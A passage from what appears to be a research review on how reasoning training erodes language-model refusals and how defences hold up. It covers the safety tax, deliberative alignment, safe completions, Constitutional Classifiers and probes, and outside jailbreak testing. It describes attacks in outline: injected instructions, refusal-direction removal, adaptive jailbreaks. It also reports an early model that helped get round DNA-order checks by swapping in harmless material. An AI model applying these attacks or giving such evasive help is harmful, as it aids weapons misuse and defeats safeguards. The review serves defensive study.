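In these experiments, reinforcement learning did much less damage to refusals than imitation, but it did not always preserve them. Across several Qwen models, reinforcement learning lowered the rate of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points on average, while imitation raised it by 24.8. But some of the models trained by reinforcement learning had rarely refused to begin with. One mathematics model already gave harmful answers to 63% of the largest test set before this training. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which did refuse most requests, went from 9.9% to 15.7% on that set after reinforcement learning. Two models trained from it by imitation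 reached 27.5% and 50.3%.

Yong and Bach found high rates of harmful answers in two models that they list as trained only by reinforcement learning, Nemotron and UniReason. UniReason is the better counterexample, because Nemotron's developers started from a model that already imitated DeepSeek-R1. A fair test would train one copy of a chat model by reinforcement learning and another by imitation, then judge their answers by the same standard.

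### Accuracy lost to safety training

The reverse effect, in which safety training weakens mathematics, is called the safety tax. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained s1.1-32B on 1,000 safety examples. One set, DirectRefusal, paired harmful questions with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, had long chains of thought. The table shows the average score on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that received harmful answers.

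| Stage of training | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen chat model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training, then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After reasoning training, then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal lowered accuracy by more than the reasoning training had raised it. One likely reason is that the model was trained on a thousand examples of very brief reasoning and began to reason briefly about everything. Accuracy alone can't confirm this, because an answer is marked wrong whether the model stopped reasoning too early, miscalculated or refused the question.

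Two other models, also built on Qwen, lost about 15 points on the science test after DirectRefusal. After SafeChain, the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost only one point, but its rate of harmful answers fell only modestly, from 50.7% to 42.1%. The third model, LIMO, lost 8 points after SafeChain and became no safer.

Huang and colleagues noticed that SafeChain's examples came from another DeepSeek model, and suggested that training on familiar text does less damage. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by having s1.1-7B rewrite the safety examples in its own words before it was trained on them. They discarded rewordings that rambled or commented on the task. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and responded safely to 38.3% of harmful requests.

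| Safety examples | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, model's own wording | Safe responses, original wording | Safe responses, model's own wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewording helped a lot for two of the sets and only a little for STAR-1. After training on DirectRefusal, the GSM8K score was 71.1% with rewording and 26.6% without it, compared with 81.0% before any safety training. The explanation makes sense, because training changes a model most on text to which it assigns the lowest probability. R1-ACT's poor result also suggests that brief reasoning isn't the whole problem, since its examples include reasoning about what a request means and whether it is harmful.

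The amount of safety training may also matter. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to bring out effective refusals. Their STAR-1 result differs from Yong and Bach's, although both teams worked with s1.1-7B and examples from STAR-1. Training on STAR-1 after the reasoning training lowered accuracy by 17 points, while mixing 50 of its examples into the reasoning training did not noticeably lower it. The second approach used far fewer examples and a different order, so it isn't clear whether the number or the order made the difference.

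Researchers disagree about whether some tax is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as inevitable and notes that a slight loss remains even with methods meant to prevent it. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as whatever drop in reasoning performance follows safety training, so it can be zero. The second definition seems better because the size of the loss depends so much on the training.

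Strong reasoning and refusals can coexist. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 open models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models, including gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. But these two were safe only relative to the other models, since nearly all of NBC's attempts to jailbreak them succeeded. Comparing finished models also doesn't show what either would have scored without its safety training.

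### Shared machinery, forgetting or compliance?

Mathematics and refusal might depend on some of the same parts of a model, so that improving one disturbs the other. Yan and colleagues switched off neurons that were especially active when a model refused. Harmful responses rose by 13.3 percentage points, and accuracy in mathematics fell by 18.2 points. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered accuracy by only 7.3 points and did not increase harmful responses.

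They also measured how far training on mathematics weakened these neurons' activity on harmful requests ($\delta_{\text{safe}}$) and strengthened it on mathematics ($\delta_{\text{math}}$), and combined the two:

$$\text{RAS} = \frac{2\,\delta_{\text{safe}}\,\delta_{\text{math}}}{\delta_{\text{safe}}+\delta_{\text{math}}}$$

The score is high only when both changes are large. During training on GSM8K, its correlation with the rate of harmful responses was 0.89 in Qwen3-4B but only 0.30 in Phi-3.5-mini.

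This is some evidence of overlap, but the neurons may be important for everything the models do. Arditi and colleagues' results are evidence against overlap, since the models they stopped from refusing kept nearly all of their mathematical ability.

Forgetting could explain why training on ordinary data weakened refusals in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama. But the models can't have forgotten very much if ten or fifty examples restore their refusals and they can still label a request as harmful. Yan and colleagues also found that Qwen3-32B gave harmful responses 23.1% of the time with its chain of thought switched on and 7.6% with it off. Forgetting can't explain this difference, because the model's parameters were the same in both cases.

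A general shift towards compliance fits s1.1 best, since its activations leaned towards complying before it began to reason. Such a shift would also explain why lists and other direct answers do so much harm. The copying experiment fits this account poorly, because copying on request is also a form of compliance but did no damage. It fits simple forgetting equally poorly. However, copying may have been so easy that the training barely changed the models.

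One experiment could separate the three explanations. Researchers would train two copies of a chat model on the same mathematics, holding the refusal neurons fixed in the first and leaving the second free to change. They would also test whether the second copy keeps an unrelated habit, such as a preferred layout for letters, that the model originally learned at the same stage as refusal. The habit should be about as lightly learned as refusal, because a more firmly learned one might survive just because it was harder to forget.

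| Cause of weaker refusals | Mathematics with refusal neurons fixed | Unrelated habit in the free copy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared machinery | Improves less | Survives |
| Forgetting | Improves as usual | Weakens too |
| Shift towards compliance | Improves as usual | Survives |

If compliance is the cause, the free copy should also agree more often when a user insists on a wrong sum, even though it has become better at mathematics.

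## What makes refusals hold, and how well?

Refusals hold best when developers combine several defences, because each one has different weaknesses. Training can teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer or to reason about a written policy, and separate classifiers can catch some of what the model still lets through. In tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published in late 2025, its experts broke two leading systems. The first took them ten minutes, and the second, released six months later, took over seven hours. Anyone who downloads a model can switch off most of these defences.

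### Refusing partway through an answer

If safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens, one remedy is to train the model on harmful requests followed by the first sentence or two of a harmful answer and then a refusal. The model then has examples of refusing at the thirtieth token as well as at the first.

Preference training can do something similar by making an entire harmful answer less likely. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary direct preference optimisation with a version that presents the training examples in planned stages. The researchers measured how strongly each method suppressed every token in 200 unsafe answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 3.3 with ordinary training and 9.0 with staged training. If these figures are natural logarithms, as such measures usually are, ordinary training made a typical unsafe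 token about 27 times less likely, and staged training made it about 8,000 times less likely.

The staged models were also more likely to refuse when started partway into a harmful answer. But the 200 answers resembled the training data, so the measurements don't show how deep the protection goes for unfamiliar requests.

Later fine-tuning can undo safety training, as happened when researchers trained chat models on ordinary mathematics questions. Qi and colleagues, who had measured how shallow safety training was, designed a form of fine-tuning that limits how much the first few tokens of a model's responses can change. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could apply this limit to every job. It can't stop someone who downloads a model and fine-tunes it to remove the refusals.

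Another approach checks the model's activations for signs of harm while it is answering. *Any-Depth Alignment* found that activations at the marker that opens the assistant's turn give a much clearer signal of harm than those at the text the model has just written, and that the signal gets clearer as a harmful answer goes on. An ordinary token, such as a line break, works much less well than the marker. A developer can therefore insert the marker at intervals, read the activations there and stop the answer if they indicate harm. The model may have written some harmful text by then, so the software would need to hold the text back until it has been checked.

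### Reasoning over a written policy

Early assistants learned to refuse by training on which answers people preferred, so nothing in their training stated the rules. Deliberative alignment, which Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in December 2024, instead teaches a reasoning model the text of the company's safety policy and trains the model to apply it.

The developers give a model a request, such as how to open a locked door without the key, along with the relevant part of the policy. That part might allow a general explanation of locks but forbid help with a burglary. The model reasons about which rule applies and writes an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, scores the result, and the developers keep the good examples. They then remove the policy from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer, so the model has to learn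 to recall the policy. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that the second model scores as following the policy.

This method needs few human-written examples, but it needs a policy clear enough to reason about and extra computation whenever the model reasons before replying. The 50 safety examples that restored most of s1.1's refusals were similar in kind.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour that remains after this training to the base model. That is plausible, because the base model learned from text that no safety policy governed, and later training leaves most of its abilities in place.

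### Does longer reasoning help?

Giving a model more time to reason about whether to refuse might make it refuse more reliably. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, using two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They had the models reason for longer, without training them against the attacks. Unusually, they tried this on both arithmetic and harmful requests.

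In the arithmetic tests, the prompt told the model to ignore a marked passage, and an adversary controlled its contents. The adversary wanted one of three wrong answers: 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. For 348 + 257, these would be 42, 606 and 4,235. Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but for any given strength, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

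Attacks did not always become steadily less successful as the model reasoned more. When the adversary wanted the correct answer times seven, the attack failed if the model did very little reasoning, became more successful with slightly more, and then failed again with more still. Zaremba and colleagues think that the model at first lacked the computation to follow the adversary's pattern, which required working out the multiplied answer, such as 4,235.

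Longer reasoning also protected models that read web pages containing planted instructions. In most settings, the attacks stopped working altogether.

Longer reasoning had mixed results on harmful requests. On a collection of 35 known jailbreaks and 60 requests that broke OpenAI's policies, the models became safer almost steadily as they reasoned longer. The safety score was demanding because it averaged only the worst tenth of the responses to each request. But when another model could adapt its attack over up to 25 attempts, longer reasoning made little difference, and the attacker usually succeeded within a few.

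Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. The attacking model often reworded a request until a helpful answer no longer broke OpenAI's policy, but the grader still judged the answer by its relevance to the original harmful request. Some attacks were therefore counted as successes even though the policy allowed the reply. The researchers compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time but can't fix a law's loopholes that way. Sums don't have this ambiguity, which is probably why the arithmetic results were so much cleaner.

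Forty human testers then attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they were attacking. They looked for 20 successful prompts at each level. The researchers tried each prompt at the other four levels, so they tested every level with 80 prompts that had worked at another level.

| Level of reasoning | Prompts from other levels that worked | Average attempts per success |
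|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

Testers had to work about twice as hard against the most reasoning as against the least. With only 80 prompts per level, the differences between 19%, 20% and 21% could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also slightly unfair to level 1, because it was tested on the prompts that had beaten level 5, while level 5 was tested on those that had beaten level 1. Even so, both measures suggest that more reasoning helps. The improvement is worth having, but it falls far short of the near-complete protection seen on sums.

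In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) later found the same benefit from extra reasoning in smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But if an attacker could see the intermediate reasoning, more reasoning consistently made the model less robust. One reason may be that each extra step is another chance for harmful information to appear, even if the final answer is a refusal. Developers who hide the chain of thought avoid this particular risk.

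*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) adds that reasoning time helps most when a model is already fairly robust, and that even light training on attacks increases the benefit. This could explain why turning on the chain of thought made Qwen3-32B give more harmful responses, while reasoning helped OpenAI's safety-trained models. Reasoning gives a model more chance to apply what it has learned, so it can't make up for missing safety training.

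### Judging the answer instead of the request

Older safety training taught models to answer fully or refuse outright, depending on whether the policy allowed the request. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) calls this approach brittle when the user's intent is unclear. For example, a question about locks may come from a tenant or a burglar. A general explanation would be fine for either, but detailed instructions for a particular door might not be.

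With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI moved to what it calls safe completions. OpenAI trains the model to give as much help as the policy allows and judges whether the answer itself is safe, so the model no longer has to classify the person's intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes two stages of training. The model first learns from examples that include reasoning about the policy. Reinforcement learning then rewards helpfulness and penalises unsafe content, with larger penalties for more serious harm. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as directing the user to a safer way of reaching the same goal.

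A simplified reward shows why this changes the model's behaviour. Suppose the reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. Detailed instructions for a break-in might earn 1 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal might earn 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and a general explanation with advice to call a locksmith might earn 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The model therefore earns the most by answering the safe part of the request.

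In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 was safer and more helpful than the older o3 on requests with both good and bad uses, and its remaining failures were less severe. The improvement against jailbreaks was smaller. The table shows how often each model produced unsafe output when OpenAI tried known jailbreaks in August 2025.

| Type of request | GPT-5, reasoning version | o3 | GPT-5, fast version | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
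| Non-violent crime | 0.5% | 1.5% | 6.6% | 6.3% |
| Violence | 0.1% | 0.8% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Sexual content | 0.5% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 3.9% |

OpenAI describes the reasoning version as generally on par with o3, and the fast version as close to GPT-4o. The gap between the reasoning models and the other two is much larger than the gap between generations. Reasoning may well explain this, though the models differ in other ways too. On a harder set of conversations, the fast version improved significantly on requests about crime but got worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's reviewers rated the sexual exploitation failures as low severity.

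*ALTSTEER* (2026) has the model refuse the same requests as before and changes only how the refusal reads, adding an explanation and constructive alternatives. This is more cautious than giving up refusals when even a partial answer could help an attacker, but it loses much of the benefit for honest users whose requests are wrongly refused.

Judging each answer separately can also miss a dangerous plan built from a series of safe answers. OpenAI has begun to address this with a safeguard outside the model that combines warning signs from several conversations. For GPT-6 Astra, it tested the safeguard on cases where no single message revealed what the user intended.

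### Classifiers outside the model

A classifier is a separate program that checks a conversation and blocks it if it looks harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's version. A language model generates large numbers of training examples from a "constitution", a written list of harmful and permissible kinds of content. If a new threat appears, the developers can change the list and generate new examples. One classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the chat model's output as it is being written.

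This first system used 23% more compute and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Neither classifier had access to the whole exchange, so a harmful answer could look harmless when checked without the question.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Anthropic's system in three steps. They first replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer together with the question. This made the defence stronger but increased the computation needed by half. They then added a smaller classifier, about a third of the size of the main one, to check every exchange first and pass only suspicious ones, about 10% of the traffic, to the main classifier. Because the smaller classifier didn't block anything itself, the system could tolerate many false alarms from it.

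In the last step, a probe took over the first check. The protected model has already computed its activations, so a probe that reads them costs almost nothing. For each token $t$, it calculates a score

$$z_t = w \cdot \phi_t + b$$

where $\phi_t$ is the list of activations, and $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training. A higher score means that the text looks more harmful. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate language model. That is roughly 21,000 times cheaper.

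Training the probe was harder than it sounds, because the labels apply to whole conversations. Imagine two conversations that open with the same harmless chemistry question, after which only one turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% chance of harm throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens, to smooth out isolated spikes, and gave each position in the conversation a weight of

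$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score. A position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless without much penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation costs it a lot.

The finished system passes about 5.5% of traffic to a language-model classifier, then combines the probe's score with the classifier's, weighting them 55% and 45%. The combination works better than either alone because their mistakes overlap less than those of two language-model classifiers.

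Anthropic tested each version by paying people to look for jailbreaks that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Cost relative to older design | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
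|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

These costs cover only the classifiers. If the older design still added 23% to the cost of running the model, the newest would add less than 1%.

There is good evidence that the new designs as a group are stronger than the older one. Testers found 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on the new designs, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older one. The evidence is too thin to rank the new designs against each other. Testers found only one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the final system, but they would have found about 1.7 at the two-stage system's rate, so the difference could easily be luck. The bounties, questions and protected models also changed between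 tests.

No one found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions in the final test, which took an estimated 1,736 hours. The two-stage system had passed the same test, but experts outside the bounty programme later broke it with considerable effort and automated tools.

The final system refused about one request in 2,000 during December 2025. Some of those requests may have been harmful, so the false-alarm rate may be lower, but most of the refusals were probably mistakes because harmful requests are so rare in ordinary traffic. The drop from 0.38% overstates the progress. The rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so much of the improvement came before the exchange classifier. The mistakes probably affect some users more than others, because the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the other classifiers did.

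### Why a classifier is less reliable than a calculator

Using a classifier to check for harm is a little like using a calculator for sums, since both move a task from the chat model to a tool better suited to it. One advantage of the classifier is that the company's software runs it on every exchange, while a chat model can fail to use its calculator or copy the result wrongly.

The calculator has the advantage in everything else. The sum 348 + 257 has one answer, and any two working calculators agree on it. Harm is a matter of judgement, so a classifier has to learn it from examples, which come from a policy that people might have written differently. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes downloadable classifiers that take the policy as part of their input, so the same message could pass under one company's rules and fail under another's.

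A classifier also needs a threshold. Anthropic set most of its thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats. A lower threshold would catch more attacks and block more honest users. People have to choose the balance because mathematics doesn't determine it, whereas building a calculator involves no such choice.

Checking the classifier is difficult for the same reason. When the adversary in Zaremba and colleagues' experiment wanted the answer 42, anyone could see whether the attack had worked, but for harmful requests, even human evaluators often struggled to agree. Cunningham and colleagues used language models to grade how much detail each answer contained. Unlike the rules of addition, attacks on classifiers change, so a classifier that worked last month may fail when someone finds a new approach.

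### How well the newest systems hold

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the safeguards of the leading AI companies with their cooperation. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. These attacks worked across many kinds of harmful request and got answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

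However, the effort required had risen a great deal. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one system's protections against biological misuse, but over seven hours for a system released six months later. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. It attributes the increase to added layers of defence, including deliberative alignment and Constitutional Classifiers.

The improvement was uneven. Simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and protection was usually much weaker for subjects other than biology. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies said that getting past the protections took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A few months later, GAO investigators got plans for a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid, which fits this pattern because neither involved biology.

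More capable models weren't reliably safer. Across the models in one competition, scores on a difficult science test accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI concludes that protection depends mainly on how much work a developer puts into it.

Defenders did not stay ahead for long. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Its newest published test of OpenAI's models, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026), doesn't update these results, because the testers had the cybersecurity safeguards switched off to measure what the models could do.

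A more recent outside comparison, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), comes from FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. It reports how much it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The cost was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's methods did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but other methods might.

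GPT-5.6 Sol's success probably owed a lot to its outer layers. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests on the company's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. That is a large improvement in the model itself, but an attacker can keep trying, so the model still needs the classifiers and account checks around it.

The system card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, also reports jailbreak tests with the outer safeguards removed. The prompts covered biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacking models had written the prompts to beat earlier OpenAI models, so the comparison was bound to favour the new one. As a partial check, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training, and GPT-6 Astra still refused at high rates. OpenAI found that the model refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessors,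 so it didn't become safer just by refusing more of everything.

Two months later, tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed why layers matter. SecureBio, an independent group that studies biological risks, tested the model before its November release. One test asked it to help get round the checks that companies make on DNA orders. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the biological classifiers off refused only 2.1% of the requests, although earlier models under the same conditions had refused all of them. With the full safeguards on, the system blocked every request.

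In some cases, the early version replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and kept helping. SecureBio pointed out that a user could apply the same help to the dangerous material. An answer can therefore resemble a safe completion and still be almost as useful to an attacker.

Within about a week of the preliminary findings, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request with the classifiers off. This shows OpenAI could fix the fault quickly once someone had found it. It is weaker evidence that the fix extends to neighbouring tasks, because SecureBio's result comes from the same test that revealed the problem. Without the outside test, users might have relied on one layer of protection where OpenAI had intended two.

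### Models that anyone can download

Most of these defences work only if the developer controls the computer that runs the model. Once a company has published a model's weights (its parameters), users can run the model on their own computers. Conversations there don't pass through the classifiers on the company's servers, and users can leave out any classifiers that come with the download.

A downloaded model still has its own refusals, but whoever holds the copy can remove them, as the experiments on the refusal direction suggested. AISI describes basic removal techniques as cheap, and notes that a developer can't fix a weakness in copies it no longer hosts. Davies found downloadable models 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

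Altered models have become easy to find. In May 2026, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that the hosting site Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one common method, up from about 600 in 2024. These figures don't show how many people use the models, and developers can't see what people ask them. Some uses are legitimate, such as cybersecurity research and simulating possible terrorist attacks for the police.

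A downloadable classifier such as gpt-oss-safeguard can help a business protect its own customers, but it can't stop someone who runs the model alone and wants the harmful answer.

A more promising defence is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so the model has less of it to reveal if its refusals fail. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well on open protein models. Filtering removed the targeted abilities and mostly preserved the others. Someone with the missing data may be able to undo the protection by fine-tuning the model on it, but that is harder than switching off a refusal.

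If only the most advanced closed models have a dangerous ability, strong safeguards on them can still delay the point at which anyone can use it freely, giving governments and companies time to prepare. In cybersecurity the delay is short. AISI found in 2026 that leading open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.
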